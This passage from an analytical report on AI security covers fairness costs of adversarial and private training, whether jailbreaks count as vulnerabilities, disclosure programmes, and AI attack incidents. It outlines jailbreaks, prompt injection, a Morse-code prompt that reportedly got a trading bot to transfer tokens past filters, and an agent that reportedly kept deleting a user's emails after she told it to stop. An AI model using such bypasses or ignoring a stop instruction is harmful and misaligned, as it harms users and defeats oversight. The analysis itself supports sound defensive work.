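Tuovinen and Halunen doubt that this is a trade-off, and suggest treating it as a reminder to defend such systems carefully. They are probably right about leaked records, because a bank can give an applicant reasons without showing anyone else's file. The fraudster is a harder case, because an honest applicant needs to know about the job requirement to do better next time, and the bank can't tell the honest applicant without telling the fraudster. The bank can confirm employment with the employer, though, which costs money but doesn't reduce transparency.

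People can also overestimate a trade-off. Tuovinen and Halunen note that recent experiments have challenged researchers' long-held assumption that a model has to be less accurate to be explainable.

### Robustness training and unequal errors

A common defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer alters the training examples as an attacker would and trains the model to get them right anyway. Formally, the developer looks for the model *f* that minimises the average of

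max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), over all alterations *δ* no larger than *ε*

where *x* is an input, *y* is the correct label and *L* measures the error. The model therefore trains on the worst small change to each example.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that the costs and benefits of this defence are uneven. They used a standard collection of small pictures with equal numbers in each class. The table gives error rates, in per cent, for the two hardest and two easiest classes they highlight:

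| Class | Normal images, ordinary training | Normal images, adversarial training | Attacked images, ordinary training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 100 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 100 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 100 | 34.3 |

The defence raised the error rate on normal cat pictures by 23.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for cars, and it also protected cat pictures the least. Error rates roughly tripled for both, so on normal images the defence mostly magnified an existing difference. The difference in protection is new, because the attack succeeded against every image without the defence.

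Xu and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Adversarial training treats each example as if an attacker had pushed it towards the other class, which in effect brings the two classes closer together. The best dividing line moves towards the harder class, so the classifier makes more errors on that class and fewer on the easier one.

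The groups in this experiment are kinds of object, not people. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face identification system might likewise protect some ethnic communities less than others, but they didn't test one. The problem seems partly fixable. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports that training a robust model for two more passes through the data, using a method designed for fairness, made it much fairer with little loss of average accuracy.

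Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models on 45,222 American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, without using sex as an input. The attack could change six numbers in each record, such as age and hours worked. In the table, accuracy is the average of the rates of correct predictions for high and low earners, and the gap is the percentage-point difference between the shares of men and women whom a simple model labelled as high earners.

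| Training | Accuracy, normal data (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gap, normal data | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5 | 64.1 | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| Adversarial | 74.0 | 71.9 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the gap | 69.1 | 67.3 | 9.1 | 9.2 |

Here adversarial training did not harm fairness by this measure. It left the original gap almost unchanged and prevented most of the increase the attack would have caused. Adding a limit on the gap cut it by about half, and the model was still more accurate under attack than the ordinary model. However, Rivas and Frank cite an earlier study in which adversarial training increased a different measure of unfairness on the same kind of data.

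The choice of measure matters a good deal. The share of a group that a model labels as high earners is

*P* = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *e*

where *q* is the true share of high earners, *t* is the share of them whom the model recognises, and *e* is the share of the others whom it wrongly labels as high earners. Two groups can have the same *P* and very different values of *t*. If half of each group earns more than $50,000, a model could recognise 50% of the high earners in one group and mislabel 10% of the others, while both figures are 30% in the second group. *P* is 30% either way.

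Something similar happened when Rivas and Frank limited the gap. Before, the models recognised a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women. Afterwards, they recognised a larger share of the women. Under attack, this new difference was about 10 percentage points for a small neural network. For the simple model, it was under 3 points and varied so much between the three runs that it may not be real.

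### Privacy training and small groups

Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, has a similar drawback. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) studies the usual way of achieving it. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of changes to the model's numbers that would reduce the error on that example. The private method shortens any gradient *g* longer than a limit *S* by multiplying it by *S* / ‖*g*‖, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients, so that no single record can influence the model much.

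One test of this used handwritten digits, with the number of 8s reduced from 5,851 to 500. A model trained in the ordinary way still recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. A model trained privately recognised only 77% of 8s, but 98% of 2s.

The privacy measures reduce accuracy on rare examples because the model has seen few like them, so their gradients are long. Early in training without these measures, the average gradient length was about 12 for the 8s and below 3 for common digits. With a limit of 1, the method would cut a gradient of 12 to a twelfth of its length, but a gradient of 3 only to a third. Each batch of 256 examples also contained only two or three 8s, and the noise could easily outweigh their contribution. Shortening the gradients without adding noise reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining the two.

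Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that differentially private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces when classifying gender, and more for tweets in African-American English when judging whether a post was positive. The gender test used 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Suleymanov and colleagues found that models also tend to leak more membership information about minority subgroups, so the people who most need the protection may lose the most accuracy from it.

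Later work suggests that the unequal effect of private training is not always so large. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that the effect mainly occurs when developers reuse settings from an ordinary model without adjusting them for private training. It questions how far this finding applies, since the earlier researchers did not measure accuracy directly.

*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler on income data like that used by Rivas and Frank. An ordinary neural network had an accuracy of 84.1% and a gap of 13.1 points between groups. A private network performed almost the same, at 84.0% and 13.6 points. Training a network to be both private and fair reduced the gap to 4.8 points, with an accuracy of 83.0%. A simpler type of model lost more accuracy, falling from 83.8% to 62.6% with privacy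 alone and to 74.9% with privacy and fairness together.

Group size may explain why the neural networks did so well, since women are not rare in income data. The same paper gives a lower limit on unfairness that grows in proportion to

1 / (*ε* × √(*n* × *p*))

where *n* is the number of records, *p* is the minority's share of them, and a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. By this formula, the limit is five times higher for a group that makes up 1% of the data than for one that makes up 25%. Collecting more records lowers it for both.

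### NIST's picture of trade-offs

Vassilev and colleagues say that a system's trustworthiness depends on all its attributes, but that it may be impossible to maximise them all at once. They list trade-offs between explainability and robustness, and between privacy and fairness. Optimising only for accuracy tends to make a system less robust and less fair, and optimising for robustness may make it less accurate and less fair.

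Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and robustness with a graph that has one on each axis. Each possible system is a point. Some points are bad choices because another system is better on one axis and no worse on the other. Once a developer has eliminated these, the remaining points form a curve called the Pareto front, along which any gain in accuracy reduces robustness. The developer can identify the curve mathematically but usually can't determine the best point on it that way. Vassilev and colleagues leave that decision to the organisation.

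Whether a model looks like a bad choice depends on which attributes are compared. In Rivas and Frank's results, the adversarially trained model with a limit on the gap between men and women is less accurate than the other adversarially trained model, both on normal data and under attack. It would look like a mistake if only those two accuracies were compared, but it is a reasonable choice once the gap is considered too. Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating the attributes together when testing a new defence, although they acknowledge that this makes testing more expensive and comparisons harder.

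Leaving the choice to the organisation is realistic, but the harm often falls on others. A hospital that adopts private training gets legal protection, while patients from a small minority may get worse diagnoses. Those patients would probably choose a different balance between privacy and accuracy, or ask the hospital to collect more data first.

### Recording who gains and who loses

A taxonomy could include a field for the people whose interests an attack affects. Khan and Prithula's taxonomy already lists possible victims, but because it classifies harms, it isn't designed to record that someone benefited. A fuller field might look like this:

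| Case | Usual category | Who loses | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protester wears specially made spectacles | Evasion | The police, who can't identify the protester | The protester |
| A bank robber wears the same spectacles | Evasion | The police, the bank and its customers | The robber |
| An artist posts pictures treated with Nightshade | Poisoning | The developer, and perhaps the model's users | The artist |
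| A campaign group extracts a loan model to test it for bias | Model extraction | The bank, which loses a trade secret | Applicants, if the test reveals discrimination |

The usual category puts the protester and the robber together. This helps an engineer who wants to know how the spectacles work, and it lets people with opposite views about surveillance use the same taxonomy. If analysts had to decide whether each attack was legitimate, a police department and a civil liberties group would probably end up with separate taxonomies.

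Listing gains and losses requires less judgement, but some is unavoidable. An analyst might add the public to the protester's row as a loser if they think the cameras prevent crime, or as a winner if they think the cameras discourage protest.

The field would also suit incidents better than vulnerabilities. After an incident, an analyst may know who used an attack and why. But when someone first reports that spectacles can fool a camera, anyone could use them, so the analyst would have to list every plausible case or leave the field empty.

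Classifications would also be less repeatable. In their study of conference papers, Albert, Delano and colleagues also wanted to record whether each statement assumed that technology is neutral, but they dropped the question because they couldn't assess it reliably. Judging who benefits from an attack could be just as difficult. A researcher could test this by asking police analysts and civil liberties lawyers to judge who gains, who loses and who is in the right in the same twenty cases, then calculating Cohen's kappa for each question. If the groups agree on who gains and who loses but not on who is in the right, the taxonomy should leave out the moral judgment.

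## Should harmful outputs be treated as security vulnerabilities?

Few AI companies treat harmful output from a chatbot, such as dangerous medical advice or instructions for a weapon, as a security vulnerability. NIST classifies deliberate attempts to get forbidden output as attacks, but does not make the moral judgment about which outputs are harmful. There are good arguments for and against calling such output a vulnerability, but both are harder to defend when nobody was trying to get it.

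### Misuse enablement

In NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, misuse enablement is the goal of an attacker who deliberately gets round the owner's technical restrictions on a generative system, such as instructions in the system prompt or training that makes the model refuse certain requests. The best-known attack of this kind is the jailbreak, which the system's main user carries out. The taxonomy's index lists only prompt injection under misuse, although the text also mentions attackers who alter a model's parameters so that it stops refusing.

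The taxonomy doesn't specify which uses are harmful. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the methods for getting round restrictions are often the same across models and kinds of misuse, so a taxonomy can cover the methods alone. A company that blocks weapon instructions and one that blocks only sexual content can therefore compare attacks and share defences. People can also use the category without agreeing on what a chatbot should refuse to do.

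The developer's choice of what to restrict determines what counts as an attack. Suppose two companies offer the same model, but only one forbids it to write satire about politicians. Tricking that company's chatbot into writing some is an attack, even though asking the other company's chatbot for the same satire is ordinary use. Misuse enablement can't occur in a model with no restrictions, so a developer could cut the number of attacks in this category to zero by removing every safeguard. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a model can do.

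### The case for: a safeguard failed

A developer that trains a model to refuse to give weapon instructions has put a protective measure in place, and probably tells customers and regulators about it. If someone finds a repeatable way round the measure, it has failed. Security staff would call a way round a login page a vulnerability whether or not the page was a good idea, and one could treat a jailbreak the same way. The second half of the CVE definition, on violating a security policy, seems to allow this.

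Under the CVE Program's rules, a phone isn't normally considered vulnerable just because a thief can take it apart. But if the phone has a specific defence against physical attacks, such as deleting the user's data after several failed logins, and someone can get round it, the rules recommend treating this as a vulnerability. By analogy, a company doesn't have to promise that its chatbot won't help to build weapons, but if it makes that promise, a way round the safeguard is a flaw in the product.

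Companies can also respond to jailbreaks much as they respond to other vulnerabilities, by fixing a specific flaw that someone has reported. Resilient Cyber describes a case from June 2026, in which Amazon researchers reportedly got Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. It then trained a better classifier, a smaller model that screens conversations for harmful requests and answers. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and a US government centre verified this figure. By June 30 Anthropic was restoring access to Fable 5.

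### The case against: a general-purpose tool with arbitrary limits

One objection is that the user is to blame for misusing a general-purpose tool. Piao and colleagues compare such tools to spell-checkers, whose makers aren't expected to stop them from correcting an abusive letter. The comparison works for a chatbot that polishes the same letter, but less well for one that guides a novice through making a weapon, because the novice may have had no other way to learn.

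Anthropic's proposed severity score for jailbreaks takes account of this difference. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, on the model of CVSS. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- Breadth: how many different harmful tasks the same technique works for.
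- Ease of weaponization: how much skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can find out about the technique.

The Fable 5 case might have scored low on the first criterion. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could reproduce the same demonstrations, so an attacker may have gained little from the safeguard's failure. Resilient Cyber adds that the criteria don't cover what the model is connected to. A jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems.

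Another objection is that the restrictions are arbitrary. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. The Resilient Cyber article describes a case in which a request to Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks triggered a classifier, and an older model took over. Rewording the request to get past the classifier would arguably have been misuse enablement, even though the result would have been only a reading list.

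There is also a more technical objection. In June 2026 the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Under the CVE Program's rules, a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability. The exceptions are methods that are fundamentally ineffective and specific flaws in their implementation. So a prompt that gets past a classifier probably wouldn't qualify, but a software bug that switches the classifier off in one app might. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a model's trained refusals, since those aren't exactly a detection method.

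A weaker objection is that developers can't fully fix jailbreaks. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but the current rules recommend assigning a number whether or not a fix is available.

Together, these objections make a good case against giving every jailbreak a CVE number. They make a much weaker case for a company turning reports away, because it can't judge how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities until someone reports it.

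### Harmful output that nobody tried to get

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot not to recommend extreme diets. A teenage dancer asks how to lose weight before a competition, and the chatbot gives her a plan that could put her in hospital. She used no tricks and didn't know there was a restriction.

The argument from failed safeguards applies to the dancer's case at least as well as to a jailbreak, because the safeguard failed without anyone trying to bypass it. But her case isn't misuse enablement, which requires a deliberate attempt to get round a restriction. It also fits the CVE definition poorly. The developer's rule about diets might count as a policy, but it's hard to call it a security policy when there is no attacker to keep out. Anyone who calls jailbreaks vulnerabilities because a safeguard failed should either call her case one too or explain why an attacker makes the difference.

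The argument about general-purpose tools is no more convincing. It excuses the developer only when the user is at fault, but the dancer didn't misuse anything, and few people would call a rule against dangerous diets arbitrary.

If a stranger had hidden instructions in a web page to make the chatbot give the dancer the same plan, this would clearly be an attack. Vassilev and colleagues would class it as an integrity violation through indirect prompt injection. She would be in the same danger either way, but a company that accepts only security reports would want a report about the web page and might have no channel for one about the ordinary question.

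When a model gives dangerous advice in answer to an ordinary question, it seems best to treat this as a product safety failure and to make someone responsible for such failures. Calling it a vulnerability would add little, except that companies often have a team, a deadline and a budget for fixing vulnerabilities and may have none of these for dangerous advice.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues took their 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market analyst Gartner. They found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI risks.

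Those 48 vendors' policies contained the 140 mentions of AI vulnerabilities discussed earlier. The table gives the share of mentions in which a vendor said that it would accept reports:

| Type of problem | In scope | All mentions | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as unauthorised access to data | 29 | 32 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
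| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 | 14% |

In places, Piao and colleagues give 17% for hallucination and 42% for harmful output, but their counts work out at 14% and 45%.

The percentages are easy to misread because the denominators are small and exclude most vendors. The 27% for jailbreaking is 3 mentions out of 11, so one more vendor accepting jailbreaks would have raised it to a third. The figure for harmful output may overstate vendors' acceptance of such reports, because the category includes "insecure" output, which can be a conventional security problem. By another count in the same study, only 5% of all 264 vendors accepted reports about content problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation.

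Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI problems. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Others cited low risk or results they couldn't reproduce, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair answer when someone makes a chatbot swear at them, but a poor one for weapon instructions, which put people outside the session at risk.

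The largest group, 115 vendors, had a way to report vulnerabilities but hadn't updated their policies to address AI. These vendors may still accept reports of AI vulnerabilities. The policy of Cursor, a coding tool, didn't mention them, but the company had fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Still, a researcher who finds a jailbreak can't tell from a policy that doesn't mention AI whether the vendor wants a report.

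Vendors that accept reports of AI flaws may consider them as serious as conventional flaws. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional flaws, 9 paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and 4 paid less.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their sample. They say most public incidents concern content safety, but in their breakdown the share is 41%, with 26% for discrimination and toxicity and 15% for misinformation. They also give a figure of 47% for toxic content and false information alone, which can't be right if each incident has one label, because these two categories are only part of the 41%. Another 29% of incidents involved security attacks or models that weren't capable or robust enough for their task.

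What people report in public doesn't match what vendors invite them to report. This doesn't prove that vendors neglect harmful content, since some handle it through other channels. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least monitor harmful content and provide a dedicated way to report it, but they don't argue that vendors should accept it as a vulnerability.

### Current rules

OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers, which dates from November 2025, excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. In March 2026 the company introduced a public reward programme for safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Through it, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time and makes the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The company excludes jailbreaks from this programme too, giving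 the examples of a model that uses rude language or provides information that anyone could find with a search engine.

However, OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks. In 2026 it turned a reward scheme for its biology safeguards into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To earn this, a researcher has to find a universal jailbreak that defeats a set challenge on biological safety. The company evidently cares more about what a jailbreak could lead to than about whether it is a vulnerability. That is a sensible way to decide what to pay for, but a researcher outside the programme who finds a serious jailbreak may not know where to report it.

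Google divides its rules in a similar way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three in its vulnerability programme. Google sends content problems to separate channels.

The CVE Program hasn't settled the question either. Its board minutes describe a draft guide to when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get a CVE number. The GitLab flaw mentioned earlier clearly qualifies because it exposed private material. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists it as CVE-2024-3303. The flaw would have been much less likely to get a number if the same method had only made GitLab's assistant write something offensive.

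Under the CVE Program's rules, which took effect in August 2026, an organisation that still can't clearly decide, after a reasonable effort, whether an issue is a vulnerability should assign it a CVE number. If people come to agree about a "vulnerability-like" issue, the programme has to consider updating its rules. Other organisations should also accept a company's finding that its own product has a vulnerability. So a developer that wanted CVE numbers for jailbreaks of its models could probably get them, but few developers seem to want them.

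### Reporting flaws that are not vulnerabilities

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure, for behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. It starts with an extended model card, a document in which the developer describes what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems it doesn't plan to fix. For instance, the developer of an image generator might use the card to promise pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias.

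Someone who finds a flaw submits examples of inputs and of outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer checks that the examples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. The developer can reject a report on statistical grounds, for instance if the examples are a biased sample. The person who reported the flaw can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the developer's confidential data without making it public. If the panel accepts the report, the developer has to start work on the problem. The researchers also want software to check reported flaws automatically and to test later versions of the model for the same flaws.

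The process doesn't require an attacker. If the chatbot's model card included a promise of safe health advice, the dancer's diet plan could be a flaw. A loan model's bias could also be a flaw, however it arose, if the bank promised equal treatment in the model card.

The developer writes the card, which is an obvious weakness. Cattell and colleagues suggest that the card's scope section should exclude known problems that the developer doesn't intend to fix, or can't fix, within a year. A developer could therefore rule out reports of jailbreaks by declaring that its model has no protection against them. As with misuse enablement, the least ambitious developer has the fewest recorded failures. The proposal's "common use" clause partly addresses this by bringing popular uses into scope even if the developer never planned for them. If many people asked the chatbot about diets, the developer would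 have to accept reports about its answers. But the proposal doesn't specify how many users make a use common.

Most of the process was untested when it was published. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* explains that the organisers of a later public exercise in attacking AI models tried parts of the process.

Longpre and colleagues focus on the reporting form. They compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and found that people who discover flaws often don't know where to send them. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and someone who found a flaw affecting several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company.

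Their own system, FLARE-AI, accepts reports of every kind of flaw. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. A third question identifies child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, so the system shows users where to report it instead of accepting it. The answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, and users can send the finished report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

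The main advantage is that the dancer's mother could report the diet plan without knowing whether it was a vulnerability. However, the question of whether someone could use a flaw maliciously won't sort reports very reliably, because with enough imagination the answer is nearly always yes. The definitions don't help, because Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability". They also acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves a choice about acceptable behaviour, which others may dispute. There is no evidence yet on whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

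### The case for separate security reporting

A single reporting form for all AI incidents may not suit attacks. In the position paper *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues argue that adapting existing methods from either cybersecurity or general AI incident reporting to AI security is "doomed to fail". General AI incident reporting concentrates on harm. For example, the OECD's standard set of 29 reporting fields covers who was harmed and how, but none concerns the attacker.

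Cybersecurity reporting has different drawbacks. It works best for a distinct bug that someone can fix, in code that others can inspect. Attacks on AI tend to work against many models, often one query at a time, and companies keep the models secret. Bieringer and colleagues therefore want reports to show which weaknesses attackers are exploiting, since researchers already know most of the weaknesses. Where a company can't share its model, it could identify the cause of an incident and demonstrate the same problem on a public model. They also want an independent third party to oversee reporting.

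A useful proposal for handling jailbreaks is the "disclosure dataset", a collection of harmful inputs that companies would share in batches so that every developer could use them to strengthen its next model. Batches suit jailbreaks better than individual CVE records because blocking one prompt achieves little if an attacker can reword it. Publishing in batches would also give developers time to limit access or add other protections before the inputs are published.

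Bieringer and colleagues' proposal would still leave out the dancer's case, because it covers only incidents that attackers cause. They do recognise that the same output can matter in one application and not in another. Their example is a vision system that confuses red and green, an error that is far more serious in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. The harm from text also depends on the application, since a detailed answer about poisons may be appropriate in a tool for toxicologists but reckless in a children's toy.

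FLARE-AI partly addresses their objection to general reporting, because it asks for details of an attack only when malicious use is plausible. But it can't make developers share what they learn. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Someone who reports a jailbreak to only one company may leave the others exposed.

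## How much real harm have these vulnerabilities caused?

The documented harm from attacks on AI systems is small, though some attacks probably never become public. Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases in November 2023 and found only six incidents in which they thought someone had clearly exploited a weakness in an AI system and done real damage. Reports of attacks have increased since then, but many of the newer ones concern criminals using AI as a tool rather than exploiting weaknesses in it.

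### The search of six databases

Four of the databases collect problems with AI: the AI Incident Database, AVID, AIAAIC (which also covers other kinds of automation) and Where in the World is AI?, which maps both helpful and harmful uses. The other two, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, cover computer security in general.

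An entry had to meet four criteria:

- Incident: a reliable report describes a real event, not a hypothetical scenario or an unconfirmed allegation.
- Intrusion: someone deliberately exploited a weakness.
- Impact: the event caused demonstrable harm.
- Intelligence: the weakness was in an AI component. A traditional software flaw in an AI system doesn't count.

A loan model that is unfair by accident fails the second criterion, and the experiment with altered road signs fails the third.

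AIAAIC had about 1,400 entries and the AI Incident Database about 650, so Tuovinen and Halunen searched both for words that suggest an attack, such as "exploit" and "hack". They searched the security databases for words that suggest AI, such as "model" and "prompt". They checked every entry in AVID, which had fewer than 50, and the harmful cases on the map.

Besides the 6 full matches, 27 incidents met three criteria fully and the fourth in part. Most of these were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Another 8 were possible matches, but their entries had too little detail to confirm them, sometimes because the only source was behind a paywall. The wider group includes facial recognition systems that accepted a flat photograph, voice recognition that couldn't tell identical twins apart, and customer service robots that let strangers spy through their sensors. The two security databases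 yielded no matches of any kind.

### Do the six matches meet the criteria?

| Target | What the attackers did | Recorded impact |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot | Provoked it into inflammatory replies | Users saw hate speech |
| Facebook's fact-checking system | Made small changes to posts so that the filter missed them | Users saw false claims about COVID-19 |
| remoteli.io, a Twitter bot | Used prompt injection to make it follow their instructions | The bot behaved in ways its owner didn't intend |
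| TikTok's content moderation | Uploaded many different versions of a suicide video | Users saw traumatising content |
| A Chinese local government's tax system | Hijacked a camera to get past facial recognition | Fraudulent invoices worth $77 million |
| PyTorch, a software library for machine learning | Replaced a component it depends on with malicious code | An unknown number of people downloaded the code |

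The PyTorch case doesn't seem to meet the fourth criterion, because the attackers tampered with the supply of software and the same method would have worked on a spreadsheet library. Siva Kumar and colleagues' list of failure modes includes supply chain attacks, so the case may well belong in a taxonomy of attacks on AI, but Tuovinen and Halunen set out to exclude traditional flaws. Whether the case meets the third criterion is also doubtful, because the number of downloads doesn't show what the code did to anyone.

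The remoteli.io bot, by contrast, had the kind of weakness the fourth criterion requires, because its language model treated strangers' messages as instructions. But the only recorded impact is that the bot misbehaved, which shows that the attack worked but not that it harmed anyone, though it may have embarrassed the owner. Many of the demonstrations among the 27 partial matches did about as much damage, so it would be more consistent to put this case with them.

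The tax fraud is harder to judge. If the attackers replaced the camera's live picture with a prepared video, the device had a weakness that allowed the switch, and the facial recognition system had another that let it accept the video as a live person. The case then meets the fourth criterion at least in part. It is the only one of the six cases with a figure for the loss.

In the remaining three cases, Tay, Facebook and TikTok, the people harmed were users who happened to see something hateful, false or distressing, and there is no measure of how many were affected or how badly. On a strict reading, then, the search found three or four full matches. Tuovinen and Halunen cite an estimate that cybercrime costs around $10 trillion a year, and $77 million is less than 0.001% of that.

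### Four explanations for the low count

Tuovinen and Halunen suggest four possible reasons for finding so few incidents:

1. Such attacks are rare.
2. They happen, but victims don't report them, perhaps to protect their reputations.
3. People report them, but the reports go somewhere other than these databases.
4. The databases contain them, but the search missed them.

They assume that all four played some part and have no evidence about how much each one mattered. Each would need a different test.

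The fourth is the easiest to check. A keyword search will miss a report that customers "talked a chatbot into" giving refunds, since it contains none of the usual words for an attack. Researchers could read a random sample of the entries the search left out. If a sample of 200 from 1,900 such entries contained two full matches, the search probably missed about 19 in total.

To test the third, researchers could collect incidents from other places, such as court records and security companies' reports, and see how many also appear in the databases. If one collection has *a* incidents, another has *b*, and *m* appear in both, a rough estimate of the total is

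*N* ≈ (*a* × *b*) / *m*

With 20 incidents in one collection, 15 in the other and 5 in both, the estimated total is 60. The method assumes that the collections are independent, but incident databases often rely on the same news stories, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also can't account for attacks that nobody would ever report.

To learn about incidents that victims haven't made public, researchers have to ask them in confidence. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) compared nine collections of incidents as they stood in June 2024. Only one used anonymous reports, and it contained 32 incidents. That is several times the number of full matches in the six public databases, which suggests that those databases miss some incidents because victims don't disclose them. However, Bieringer and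 colleagues define an AI security incident broadly enough to include potential compromises, so the 32 may not all involve harm. They also concluded that such incidents didn't seem to be widespread.

The first explanation is the hardest to confirm because it is what remains if the others are ruled out. The best evidence would probably come from companies' logs or from decoy chatbots set up to attract attackers. Even then, researchers would learn how often people attempt attacks but not how often those attacks hurt anyone.

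The security databases may have returned nothing for a simpler reason. Tuovinen and Halunen suspect that some AI flaws are missing from these databases because security staff don't recognise them as vulnerabilities. Vendors' reluctance to accept reports of jailbreaks makes this plausible.

### What the counts since 2023 measure

Incident databases have grown quickly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), a regular summary on the AI Incident Database's blog, lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. Atherton's February 2026 roundup lists 108 for the next three months, and the August 2026 roundup lists 148 for May to July. By mid-November 2026, the database had reached Incident 1828.

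This growth doesn't show that harm is rising at the same rate. Incident numbers follow the date of entry, which may be years after the event. Atherton warns that clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, after noticing faked videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton worked backwards through the local news and added a group of older incidents.

Few of the 148 new entries concern attacks on AI. Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence operations, and 19 under errors in court filings and other formal records. Only 11 were in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Of those 11, at least three describe attacks on an AI system, at least three describe attackers using AI, and at least three had no attacker. In one of the incidents without an attacker, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails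 of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, although she told it to stop.

Larger counts are even less useful for measuring the harm these vulnerabilities have caused. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to label news stories, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. They include an airline's job cuts and a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report on incidents involving agents, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm.

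Some researchers rate the severity of incidents as well as counting them. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 types of harm, from physical injury to what it calls epistemic harm, each rated on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. A language model assigns the ratings, and MIT reports that they match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. The ratings depend on which incidents people submit, and they leave out harm that builds up across many small events.

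Vulnerability records provide little information about harm either. The 19 entries under CWE-1427, the weakness that covers badly built prompts, show that real products had such flaws. But a flaw can receive a CVE number without anyone having exploited it.

### Recent attacks and the four criteria

Applying the criteria to four cases from 2026 gives quite different results. The first three cases are in Atherton's list and the last is in the OECD monitor.

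| Case | Intrusion | Demonstrated harm | Flaw in an AI component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading bot linked to Grok transfers $200,000 in tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's AI support bot helps people take over Instagram accounts | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| A petition to a Brazilian labour court contains hidden instructions | Yes | No | Yes |
| A breach exposes data from over 100 Korean companies' Claude accounts | Yes | Yes | No |

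The table leaves out the first criterion, a reliable report of a real event. Atherton's titles for the first three entries all include "reportedly", so a strict analyst would want to see the evidence before counting any of them.

The trading bot is the closest match. A user of the social network X reportedly used a Morse code prompt to get the bot, which was connected to the chatbot Grok, to send the tokens. The code may have hidden the request from filters that look for ordinary words. The attack depended on a model following instructions in a stranger's message, though one could also reasonably blame the decision to let a chatbot's output trigger payments without a person's approval. Judging by the title alone, the harm was purely financial.

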